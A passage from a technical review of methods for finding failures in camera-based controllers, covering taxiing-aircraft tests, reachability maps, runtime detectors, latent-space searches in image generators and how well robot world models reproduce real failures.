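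The effect of clouds depended on the time of day. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky, even though those images were bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, moves across it during the afternoon and is much fainter under cloud. They then ran clear-sky scenes that differed only in the hour, once with shadows and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. In the afternoon, the score fluctuated strongly with shadows and hardly at all without them, which is much better evidence that shadows were the cause than the plots alone.

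When the failing runs were repeated with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, every run met the requirement, so the failures came from the network and not the steering controller.

*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) found the same afternoon effect in a similar system. The system's success rate was high from 9 am, the hour of its training images, until 1 pm, then dropped sharply as the wing's shadow fell on the runway. A small black square, added to simulate dirt on the lens, made little difference in most parts of the image, but could send the aircraft far from the centreline when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

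TaxiNet's overall failure rate of 9.1% depends on the distribution that the Scenic program samples from. Only 7.5% of the sampled starts were in the bad stretch near the crossing, but every full 2,000 m taxi run passes the crossing. The 9.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a full run would end on the grass.

### Retraining on generated images

Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to generate new training sets of the same size as the original and trained a new network on each:

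| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread samples | 83% | 0.6% |
| More samples from the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Random samples were enough to remove the dependence on the hour and the clouds. With evenly spread samples, far fewer aircraft left the runway, but the share of runs that met the requirement differed by only one percentage point, which is within the sampling error for 4,000 runs. The network with extra images of the crossing still typically strayed several metres there and did worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway.

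Adding known failures to an existing training set was less successful. Fremont and colleagues further trained the network that had scored 82%, using 20% more images. Randomly sampled images raised its score to 85%. Images from the failure distribution found by the cross-entropy method left it at 82%, and images of the crossing lowered it to 73%.

### Computing the failing starts backwards

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tried to find every starting state from which a controller fails. They tested a different network, also called TaxiNet, on the taxiing Cessna from the pixel experiment, with the same 10 m limit at Grant County and four more runways. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its distance along the runway and its heading.

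If the light and weather are fixed, the state determines the image, and the image determines the steering command. A tester can therefore find the network's command for any state by rendering one image, without simulating a run. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, the 2022 paper that introduced the method, did this on a grid with 101 values of each of the three state variables, or about 1.03 million images. Neighbouring points were 0.22 m apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and 0.56° apart in heading.

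The computation then works backwards from the end of the run, at time T. Let l(x) be the room left before the failure line in state x, here 10 − d. Let V(x, t) be the least room left at any moment from t to T, if the aircraft is in state x at time t. This is the robustness value of the rest of the run. At time T, V equals l. One short time step Δt earlier,

V(x, t) = min{l(x), V(x + f(x)Δt, t + Δt)},

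where f(x) is how fast the state changes under the recorded command. Each state takes on the value of the state that follows it, unless the aircraft is already closer to the edge now than it will be later.

Suppose the aircraft is 9.0 m from the centreline, pointing 20° outwards, and the network responds to the camera image with a command to go straight. One second later the aircraft is 10.7 m out, which is 0.7 m past the 10 m limit, so the value is −0.7. If the controller brought the aircraft to the 9.0 m state from one 7.3 m out, that earlier state also has a value of −0.7, although the aircraft is still 2.7 m inside the limit there.

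As the time step shrinks, the rule becomes the differential equation that the researchers solve:

min{∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x), l(x) − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

The first term is zero while the value V stays constant along the aircraft's path, and the second is zero when the aircraft reaches its closest point to the runway edge. The starting states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway before time T. The images the camera records from these states are the ones to inspect.

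Grids grow quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 101 values for each of five variables would need 10.5 billion images. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore replaced the grid with a neural network, trained on about a million sampled states to satisfy the equation. The network also takes the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the cloud cover (clear or overcast) as inputs. With only six combinations of light and cloud, it saved only four hours, taking 15 compared with 19 for a grid. They needed a separate map for each runway because training a single network for all five was unstable.

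### What the maps show

Many failing starts are close to the runway's edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where the camera captures little of the centreline. Some of these failures would happen even with perfect perception. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* identifies these by computing a second map of failing starts, using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. That map is symmetrical, but the camera-based controller fails from more starts on the right of the centreline, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from there.

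Other failures depend on the aircraft's position and the light. About 110 m along the Grant County runway, the network mistook a painted side strip for the centreline in the morning and steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft taxied successfully when the researchers covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the strip was too dark to see. At 190 m, near the left edge, the aircraft succeeded in the morning but failed at night because the centreline was hard to see.

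Clouds and the evening shadow made little difference to this network, unlike the one Fremont and colleagues tested. Chakraborty and colleagues explain the small effect of clouds by an averaging step that removes much of the colour variation before the image reaches the network. A list of bad conditions for one taxiing network may therefore be wrong for another. The Boeing network that Watson et al. studied, for example, estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but in only 53.87% of dark ones.

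A single failing run shows that the aircraft turned towards the strip, but not how far the danger extends or whether it disappears at night. Julian and colleagues had to repeat their pixel disturbances from several starting points to learn that the gaps between painted dashes mattered. A map already contains such comparisons, and the researchers found the strip directly by overlaying the morning and night maps.

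The 2022 work also mapped failures of a wheeled indoor robot with five state variables, using a coarser grid of about 24 million points. This took 6.5 days, six of which were spent rendering images and running the network. The robot tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow and through a glass door with floor visible behind it. It also planned a path into one wall, and changing the wall's colour corrected the plan.

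### Cost and coverage

| | VerifAI | Grid map | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 6 | 3, with light and cloud fixed | 5 |
| Use of the simulator | Over 4,000 runs of 30 seconds | 1.03 million single images | About 1 million single images |
| Model of the aircraft's motion | X-Plane | Three equations | Three equations |
| Computing time | Not reported | 6.5 hours | 15 hours |

Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that simulating a run from each of a million states would take about 70 days, at 6 seconds per run. This estimate overstates the maps' advantage, because a tester looking for failures doesn't need a million runs. At the same speed, 4,000 runs would take less than 7 hours. Random search needed an average of 145 runs, or about 15 minutes, to find the side-strip failure once.

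Most of the saving also seems to come from reusing images rather than from working backwards. Once the commands are stored, a tester could use them to simulate runs forwards without rendering new images. Simulating in either direction requires equations for the aircraft's motion, and the ones used here assume a constant speed and an immediate response to steering. VerifAI doesn't require these equations because X-Plane simulates both the motion and the images.

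Sampling whole runs handles extra variables more easily, but covers them thinly. Four thousand points in six dimensions are about as dense as a grid with four values per variable, so they can easily miss a narrow failure. The maps are denser, but they are not proofs either. The grid can miss a marking that affects the network over less than 1.5 m, and the learned map can be wrong between its samples. Formal proofs replace the simulator's camera with a surrogate that a verifier can analyse.

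### Detecting failures during a run

Known failures can also be used to train a monitor that warns of new ones. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, ran 500 VerifAI simulations of a taxiing network and trained a decision tree to predict failure from the weather, the hour and the starting position. The tree mostly raised alerts on clear afternoons, when the shadow is visible. But the aircraft still often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of skid marks covered the centreline. When the researchers gave the monitor information about skid marks over the last ten time steps, it switched to a safe controller, which steered the aircraft back towards the centre.

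Fremont and colleagues had earlier dropped a tyre mark from their list of variables because it had almost no effect on TaxiNet. A condition that seems harmless in one form can therefore be dangerous in another.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained their detector, an image classifier, on 240,000 camera images from three runways. They labelled each image automatically by whether the aircraft's state was inside the failure tube. Labels based on the size of the perception error matched the real failures poorly.

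The alarm threshold was set so that the detector should catch 99.5% of failure images. This guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. In evening tests on the three training runways and two others, the detector caught 99.2% of failure images on average and classified 89.8% of all images correctly. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, it caught 99.9% of failure images but misclassified almost 30% of all images, nearly always as false alarms. Overall, most mistakes were close to the boundary of the tube, where safe and failing images can look almost identical.

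The simplest fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flags an image. On one runway, this cut the share of mapped states that lead to failure from 25.75% to 14.83%. These percentages are shares of the map's volume, not failure probabilities. With the earlier detector from *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), the same fallback reduced the share to 18.24%.

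The benefit of slowing down could be smaller on a real aircraft. At 25 images per second, stopping from 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 m. Each map covers only ten seconds, so some starts may count as safe because the slower aircraft has not reached the edge yet. In the model, the aircraft can also turn just as quickly at low speed, so slowing down tightens its turns. When real wheels are held at a fixed steering angle, the turn rate falls with the speed and the path stays the same.

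Another fallback, which takes the position and heading from a simulated GPS whenever the detector raises an alarm, also shrank the failure region considerably. However, an aircraft with such a sensor could use it all the time.

### Repairing the controller

Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained the network on the original training set plus failure images from the Grant County runway, labelled with the true positions and headings. This shrank the volume of failing starts by 20% and cut the average prediction error on a runway in Atlanta by 10%. But the new network did worse from some starts in Atlanta, and some of its runs there failed where another runway merges from the right.

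The improvement Chakraborty and colleagues report looks more encouraging than what Fremont and colleagues got from adding failures to the training data. Fremont and colleagues' most useful comparison was with adding random images, which helped more than adding failures. Chakraborty and colleagues report no such control, so part of their improvement may come from having more training data, whether or not it showed failures.

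An engineer can also change the steering law without changing the network. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that each estimate can be wrong by up to a fixed amount and computes which starting positions lead to failure under the worst possible errors. Repeating this for different steering-law settings shows which one leaves the largest safety margin. The method needs no images once the error limits are known, but it may guard against sequences of errors that would never occur on a real runway.

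## How does a failure search work in the latent space of an image generator?

A tester can search the latent variables of an image generator instead of changing pixels or named conditions. A conditional generator is a function G(s, z) that produces an image from a state s and latent variables z, which represent the aspects of the scene's appearance that s doesn't determine. In the taxiing example, s contains the aircraft's position and heading. The tester feeds the image into the controller C, so the steering command is C(G(s, z)). The controller still reads 128 pixels, but the search only has to choose z. A generator used this way is a surrogate camera because it replaces the simulator's camera.

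### A generator for the taxiing Cessna

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, built such a generator for the Cessna used in the pixel experiment. They recorded 10,000 X-Plane images along a 200 m stretch of the runway, from random positions up to 11 m either side of the centreline and headings up to 30° off. They shrank each image to 8 by 16 pixels, the input size the controller requires.

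The generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, but not its distance along the runway, which determines whether the image shows a painted dash or a gap. Katz and colleagues added two latent variables, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, to represent such differences.

They trained the generator as half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The other half, the discriminator D, receives an image x and a state s and estimates the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise

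average of log D(x, s) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(s, z), s)) over generated images,

and adjusts the generator to lower the second average, which falls when the discriminator takes generated images for real ones. Because the discriminator also receives the state, a realistic picture of the runway from the wrong position should score badly.

The first generator was a convolutional network, a type that works well for images but that most neural network verifiers could not handle. Katz and colleagues therefore distilled it by training a simpler network to copy its output. The simpler network has four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and about 232,000 parameters, compared with 2.76 million for the original. They trained it to reduce the pixel differences between the two networks' images for the same state and latent values, with a small bonus for images that the discriminator rated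 as real.

They also tried training a simple network directly against the discriminator. The network appeared to produce only views of the gaps between dashes, an example of mode collapse, in which a generator reproduces only a small part of the variety in its training images.

Mode collapse would badly mislead a failure search. In Julian and colleagues' experiment, the disturbed aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed the centreline at a gap between dashes. A search using the collapsed generator would show the controller a gap in every image, though no real runway looks like that. If the generator had instead collapsed onto the dashes, the search would miss the weakness because the controller would never see a gap.

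### The search as adaptive stress testing

Katz and colleagues used their generator to prove safety properties and mentioned failure search only as a further use. Adaptive stress testing (AST) needs few changes to work with such a generator. At each step, the search picks latent values z instead of a pixel change, and the controller steers by the generated image G(s, z). The rewards are the same as in the pixel search, with log p(z) as the likelihood term.

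The simulation then uses the controller's steering angle φ to update the aircraft's position and heading. In each time step Δt, the distance from the centreline changes by vΔt sin θ and the heading θ changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where the speed v is 5 m/s and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m.

The search chooses two latent values for each of about 40 images, which is only about 80 numbers in total, as many as in a search over observation errors.

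The search also no longer needs a verifier to find a harmful image at each step. A grid with 21 values for each of the two latent variables has 441 combinations, and a small network can process them all almost instantly. The simulator is also no longer a black box, because two networks and two equations have replaced X-Plane. Failures found this way occur in the generated world, so someone still has to check them against the original simulator.

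### Which latent values are likely?

With a uniform prior, the likelihood term in AST is the same for plausible and implausible images. Two latent variables that each range from −1 to 1 have a joint density of 1/4 everywhere, so every image adds log(1/4), or −1.39, to the score. Any sequence of 40 images scores −55.5, whether the centreline looks normal throughout or is almost invisible.

Failures now differ in score only by the length of the run. A failure after ten images scores −13.9, and later failures score lower. This difference depends on the scale of the latent values, as it did for pixel brightness. If they ranged from 0 to 1, runs of every length would tie.

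A Gaussian prior does rank latent values. For two independent standard normal variables, the log-likelihood, leaving out a constant, is

−(z₁² + z₂²) / 2.

This gives 0 at the origin, −1 at (1, 1) and −4 at (2, 2), so the search is biased toward failures near the centre of the latent space.

That preference comes from the choice of prior, not from the runway. A standard formula converts a uniform variable into a Gaussian one, turning 0 into 0 and 0.95 into 1.96. If a tester samples the Gaussian variable and converts it back before passing it to the taxi generator, the generator makes the same images as often as before. The images at 0 and 0.95 used to score the same, but the one at 0.95 now scores 1.92 lower.

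The share of the latent range that produces a given kind of image is more informative than p(z). Suppose one latent variable, uniform between −1 and 1, controls the centreline, and the generator draws a dash for values below 0.4 and a gap for values above it. The generator then draws gaps in 30% of images, even though every value is equally likely. A tester could estimate such shares by sampling and use them in place of p(z). The shares would match real frequencies only if the training images did and the generator reproduced those frequencies correctly.

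Gaussian priors cause another problem when there are many latent variables. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches the starting noise of Vista, a diffusion model that generates driving videos from 921,600 normally distributed random numbers. The most likely set of numbers is all zeros, but in a random draw the squares add up to about 921,600, so nearly every draw lies 960 units from the origin, give or take one or two. A search that maximised the likelihood would shrink the noise towards zero, far from anything the model normally starts from.

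Seo and colleagues therefore penalise noise whose distance from the origin differs from this typical value. They also penalise uneven spatial frequencies and correlations between the numbers. They tested the search on a simulated car whose steering reversed at random in one step out of five, where they knew which failures were possible. Without these penalties, the search often reported failures that could not happen.

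Latent variables with a physical meaning avoid much of the difficulty. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* uses a generator of colour driving images whose latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. A tester can work out how often the sun is at each altitude in a given place, so a likelihood based on altitude has a clear meaning. But this generator cannot represent variation unrelated to the sun, such as a wet road.

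Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove latent variables from the image generator in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They argue that a tester has to set wide bounds on these variables, which have no physical meaning, and that wide bounds allow images the camera would never produce. Their generator makes one image per state, which simplifies a proof but leaves a failure search only the starting state to vary.

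### A new scene in every image?

If the search can pick new latent values at each step, the scene can flicker. The light might change from noon to dusk and back within three images, and a controller might fail only because of those jumps. Keeping the same latent values throughout each run prevents this and leaves two numbers to search in the taxi example.

Neither drawing new latent values for each image nor keeping them fixed suits the taxi generator. Its latent variables mostly represent the distance along the runway, which changes by 5 m between images. New values put the dashes and gaps in random order. If the values are fixed, the controller sees the same part of the pattern for 200 m. A better generator would take this distance as part of the state, which would put the dashes in the right order. Its latent variables could then represent things that stay the same during a run, such as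 the weather.

If latent values are drawn afresh at each time step, random sampling will rarely produce lasting conditions, just as treating errors as independent makes a long run of missed detections look almost impossible. A search that optimises each value can still find such conditions, but it can also find failures that depend on changes that would never occur.

A compromise is to correlate each latent value with the last, as in the models of lasting sensor errors, so that the values drift. AST would then avoid sudden jumps unless the failure required them.

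*Stochastic World Models* keeps the sun fixed within each training drive but lets it move freely at every step of the analysis, 20 times per second. This is cautious for a proof, because the proof also covers runs with a fixed sun. But a failure found under the same rule may depend on the sun jumping from the horizon to overhead between one step and the next.

Flicker is also a problem with diffusion models. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used these models to change the scenery in a driving simulator's camera images. The models took seconds per image, and consecutive images could look drastically different. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a faster network on the diffusion models' output. This network kept each new scene more consistent as the car drove.

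### Extreme latent values

Katz and colleagues found that their generator often produced images with artefacts when a latent value was near the edge of its range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This did little harm to recall, which they measured by how closely the generator could match each training image.

Cutting the range of each of the two latent variables to 80% of its original width keeps only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the original square of latent values. If a run of 40 images draws new values from the original square for each image, the chance that all of them fall inside the smaller square is about one in 56 million. With 100 latent variables, the same cut would keep only about two ten-billionths of the original volume.

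Artefacts matter more in a failure search than in ordinary sampling, because the search moves towards whatever makes the controller fail, which can include artefacts. Under a uniform prior, the search is not penalised for moving to the edge of the latent space. *Adv3D* (2023), which searches for vehicle shapes that cause a LiDAR-based driving system to fail, reports a similar problem in which some searches ended in shapes with artefacts or oblong wheels.

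Cutting the range removes false failures of this kind, but it may also remove real ones, because an unusual but real view, such as a badly faded dash, might lie near the edge. A tester could instead search the full range and separately inspect any failures that need values beyond 0.8.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured the trade-off on single images. They pull each latent vector w towards the average w̄ by a factor ψ:

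w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

For a uniform latent variable centred on zero, ψ = 0.8 has the same effect as Katz and colleagues' cut. Merabishvili and colleagues searched for images that a classifier mislabels and asked people whether the images still showed the right object. For handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 images without the pull and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. The rate of accepted failures per starting image doubled from 2.2% to 4.4%.

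The accepted digits also became more alike, with their average visual difference falling from 0.194 to 0.152. A narrower range can therefore produce more genuine failures but fewer kinds of them. The pull had little effect on validity for pictures of clothing, where people accepted 23 of 25 images even without it.

### Searches on single images

Most latent failure searches test classifiers on one image at a time. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild it from those numbers and the type of digit or sign.

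Their search follows the gradient, changing the latent values in whatever direction makes the classifier more likely to be wrong. It then groups the failures by their latent values so an engineer can look for a common cause. It found failures for every digit and every type of sign, and was up to 75 times as effective as sampling latent values at random. It also detected faults that Speth and colleagues had deliberately put into a classifier.

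The factor of 75 is a best case, and it measures how well the search finds misread images, not whether those images would make a vehicle fail.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) describes SINVAD, which also combines a variational autoencoder with a search. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that starts from an image of one class and moves its latent values in a direction set by an example from another class. These tools, too, check a classifier's output for a single image.

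### Which searches run in closed loop?

Seo and colleagues search for failures in whole videos. They fix the vehicle's or robot's actions in advance and search for noise that makes the generated video show a bad outcome, such as a collision or spilled coffee beans. A second network scores how well the video matches a written description of that outcome. On 100 recorded robot failures, the generated videos showed the failure 94% of the time, compared with 54% for random noise. Because the actions are fixed, the search is not closed-loop, so it can't capture how a robot might change its action when it sees the beans starting to spill.

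*Stochastic World Models* runs a closed-loop search over latent values to test a car that should brake before an obstacle. It divides the starting distances (up to 60 m) and speeds (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells, and samples 5,000 combinations of start and latent values in each. With a greyscale image generator, the search found a crash in 3,464 cells.

Most of those crashes are weak evidence of a fault in the controller. Under the published equations of motion, full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so about 3,300 of the cells contain a start from which even immediate full braking comes too late. Only about 150 of the cells with crashes are therefore clear evidence of a fault in the perception network or the braking policy. The search with the colour generator found crashes in almost the same total number of cells (3,498), as expected if most of the crashes do not depend on the images.

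Baresi and colleagues also had the car drive on altered images in closed loop. In 108 simulations, they found 600 failures of four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as with the simulator's own conditions. But they chose the new scenes by writing descriptions rather than by searching the latent values for failures.

Some researchers keep the generator out of the search because generating video takes so much computation. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) needed about 1.4 GPU-hours to generate 5.4 seconds of video from six cameras. They estimate that a search for 50 dangerous scenes would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours if it generated video for every candidate.

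Instead, they connected the part of the driving network that plans the car's path to a small network that takes the true positions of other vehicles as input. Their search then adjusted another vehicle's steering and acceleration to cause a collision. The search took about 30 GPU-hours, and they generated video only for the final 50 scenes, to retrain the planner. This shortcut suits the DiffusionDrive planner because it had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions on a standard test. However, the shortcut cannot find failures caused by how a scene looks.

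| Study | What the tester varies | Closed loop during the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Speth and colleagues | Latent values of one image | No |
| Merabishvili and colleagues | Latent values of one image | No |
| Seo and colleagues | Starting noise of a video | No, the actions are fixed |
| Seyam and colleagues | Another vehicle's motion | Yes, but with true positions instead of images |
| Baresi and colleagues | Written scene descriptions | Yes, but without a latent search |
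| *Stochastic World Models* | Starting state and latent values | Yes, with random sampling |

Only the last study in the table searches an image generator's latent values in closed loop, and it samples at random rather than looking for the most likely failure. Diffusion methods such as Delecki and colleagues' DiFS account for likelihood, but they generate sequences of disturbances such as sensor errors, not camera images.

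Slow generation is a major obstacle to doing the same with realistic video. Seo and colleagues report that each video takes several minutes to generate. At five minutes each, the 2,000 runs that a tree search might use would take about a week. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a real-time generator that already supplies camera images to driving policies in closed loop, but its experiments evaluate the policies and do not search for failures.

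## Do failures in a generated world match those in the world it imitates?

A failure search that uses a surrogate camera can report false failures if the controller receives images the real camera would never record. It can also miss real failures if the surrogate never generates the images that cause them. Katz and colleagues' method for the taxiing Cessna risked both errors. Artefacts in the generated images could cause false failures, and mode collapse could hide real ones if the generator stopped producing a view that makes the controller fail.

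Missed failures are more dangerous than false ones. An engineer can try to reproduce a suspicious failure in the original simulator and discard it if it does not recur, but will not know to investigate a failure that the search missed.

### Which real images can the generator make?

Katz and colleagues measured how many real images their generator could reproduce, which they call its recall. For each image o in the training set, recorded in state s, they found the latent values z that bring the generated image closest to it:

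d(o) = minimum over z of ‖o − G(s, z)‖.

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all 128 pixels. Recall is the share of images for which d(o) is within a chosen limit. A neural network verifier computes the minimum, so a large distance means that the generator cannot make a closer image.

Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. In the worst match from the generator that Katz and colleagues chose, an edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. In the worst match from the collapsed generator, which seemed to draw only the gaps between dashes, large parts of a centreline dash were missing. The measure therefore separated the good generator from the bad one, but it can't detect invented images, because a generator that could draw any picture would have perfect recall. Detecting them requires the reverse comparison, from each generated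 image to the nearest real one.

Pixel distance also poorly predicts how the controller will react. When Julian and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.028, the disturbed image was at most 0.32 from the original, less than a third of the distance produced by flipping one pixel from black to white. A sequence of 26 such images caused the controller to steer the aircraft off the taxiway. A much larger difference may have no effect if it is in a part of the image that the network doesn't use.

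For this controller, comparing steering commands would be more relevant. The generator and controller are both continuous networks, so in any state the commands they can produce together form an unbroken range, and a verifier can compute its two ends. If the command for a real image lies within that range, some latent values give the generated aircraft exactly the same command. The controller has no memory, so matching the command for every image is enough to reproduce a whole run.

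Neither measure covers conditions missing from the real images. Katz and colleagues recorded their images along 200 m of one runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. A generator could match all of those images and still be unable to produce the runway crossing or the afternoon shadow that made Boeing's TaxiNet fail. Recall is also an average, so a generator with 97% recall might miss every image of the one view that confuses the controller if that view makes up 3% of the images.

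Katz and colleagues also simulated taxiing from nine starting positions, once with X-Plane images and once with generated ones. The paths looked similar, but the aircraft got close to the centreline every time, so the comparison could not show whether the same failures occur in both worlds.

### How robot policies fail in seven world models

Two simple equations describe how the Cessna moves, so only its camera needed a surrogate. Equations for a slipping mug or a folding towel are much harder to write. Researchers who test robot arms therefore use world models that generate each new image from earlier images and the robot's action. These models must reproduce the physics as well as the appearance.

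Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, compared how policies fail in seven such models and in the environments the models imitate. The reference runs comprise 1,500 in LIBERO, a simulator of a single robot arm, 5,000 in RoboTwin, a simulator of a two-armed robot, and 400 on a real G1 humanoid. Each policy attempted each task 50 times. Zhang and colleagues then started the same policy from the same first image in each world model and let it react to the generated images. (One of the seven ran only in RoboTwin.)

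Two AI models classified each generated run as a success or failure from its video, and an expert decided the cases where their labels differed. Two other experts labelled the type and stage of each failure. Zhang and colleagues also ran the simulator tests a second time and compared the two sets of reference runs to measure how much failures vary by chance.

The failure-reason test separates planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. For each type, it takes the difference between the shares of reference and generated runs that fail that way, then averages the two differences. In RoboTwin, this average difference ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points between the two sets of reference runs.

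Suppose 10% of a policy's reference runs end in a planning failure and 30% in an execution failure, while in the generated world the shares are 30% and 10%. The error in each share is 20 points, even though the success rate is 60% in both worlds. An engineer who saw only the generated runs would work on how the policy chooses objects, although most of the reference failures come from its grip.

The failure-stage test records where in the task the decisive mistake happens. When a policy called FastWAM had to arrange blocks by size, 66% of reference runs failed at grasping the small block and 16% at placing a block. In the world model DreamDojo, those shares were 6% and 46%. The failure rates summed over all stages were much closer, at about 88% in the reference runs and 76% in DreamDojo.

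DW05 tracked success rates in RoboTwin better than the other world models, with an average correlation of 0.597 with the reference across the five policies. Its correlation for failures at particular stages was only 0.052. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903 on the same two measures, so chance explains little of the difference.

For the failure-boundary test, Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy much less reliable. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps, and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in each simulator whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then remeasured the reference rates with new runs, so that a lucky first result could not inflate the difference. In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. For the same turn, the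 success rate rose in four of the seven world models, stayed the same in one, and fell by only 20 points in two.

Across all the RoboTwin pairs, 400 of 420 responses (95.2%) understated the change. These responses are not independent, because the seven models share the same 60 pairs. The large reference changes also partly explain the high percentage. In every RoboTwin pair that the paper illustrates, the reference drops from 100% to 0%. No model can overstate that drop, so any error on such a pair counts as an understatement.

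Each world model ran only at the two selected conditions, so the test also cannot distinguish a model with no boundary from one with a boundary in the wrong place. For example, a policy might fail in the generated world once the bottle reaches −100°, which would still mislead an engineer who needs to know how far the bottle can safely turn.

In LIBERO, some world models instead showed failures that did not occur in the reference. In DreamDojo, the policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 98–100% of runs, compared with 18–36% in the reference. In another task, turning a book from 40° to 50° lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 70%, but three world models showed no successes at either angle. False failures, like missed ones, can therefore hide where a policy starts to fail.

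Errors in failure type were smaller on the real humanoid, at 9.2 to 23.6 points. That part of the study covers only two tasks and has no boundary test.

### What success rates leave out

A policy can have the same success rate in a world model as in the real world even if it fails in different runs. Suppose it fails in 30 of 100 real runs. If 15 of those runs succeed in the world model and 15 others fail only there, the success rate is 70% in both worlds.

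Real and generated success rates can be strongly correlated and still differ widely. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses this correlation as its main measure of a world model's quality. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of real runs, and in 50%, 60% and 70% of generated runs. The correlation is 1, although the weakest policy fails in 80% of real runs and only 50% of generated ones. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two world models, which overestimated success most for the weaker versions of a policy.

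*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 world models on actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. Depending on the model, the generated video showed a failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases. A likely cause of the missing failures is that most robot training data shows successful attempts. Further training on one robot's data, mostly successes, raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion rate for normal actions from 14% to 92% but lowered its score for preserving failures from 48.7% to 23.1%. Almost all the published scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model, so small differences between models mean little.

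World models can also be too pessimistic. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their world model underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. A failure search tends to push a system into unfamiliar situations, where this model would miss failures.

A given type of world model can err in either direction. *Ctrl-World* (2025) reports that its model underestimated how often policies complete their tasks, while *GroundedDream* tested Ctrl-World on other tasks and found that the model overestimated success.

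### Studies that report good agreement

Several studies report that world models predict success rates well. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared generated runs with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 policies, with 20 real runs and 50 generated runs for each. Three other such studies, all from 2026, are *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, *DreamTrue* and *Physical Canvas*.

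| Study | Reference | Policies | Does the policy react to generated images? | Agreement on success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robots | 8 | Yes | Policies ranked accurately, but rates too low |
| Yin and colleagues | Real robot | 18 | Yes | Correlation 0.88 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Real robot | 3 | Yes | Correlation 0.89 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | 6 | No | Correlation 0.98 |
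| *DreamTrue* | Simulator | 4 | No | Rank correlation 0.94 |

In the last two studies, the world model receives a sequence of actions that the policy has already chosen. This tests whether the model shows the right outcome for those actions, but not whether the policy would choose the same actions from generated images. This gap matters because a camera-based controller's failures begin when it chooses actions from images.

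*DreamTrue* addresses invented successes, in which the earlier version of its world model showed the robot completing tasks after it had failed to grasp the object. Extra training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Yin and colleagues provide the best evidence that a generated world can also reproduce the kinds of failure seen in the real one. They compared how often each kind occurred in real and generated runs of several policies, and the distributions broadly matched. They had trained their world model on 30 hours of a robot playing with objects unsupervised, which included many missed grasps, slips and collisions. In the models they trained on other data, the most common error was "hallucinated success".

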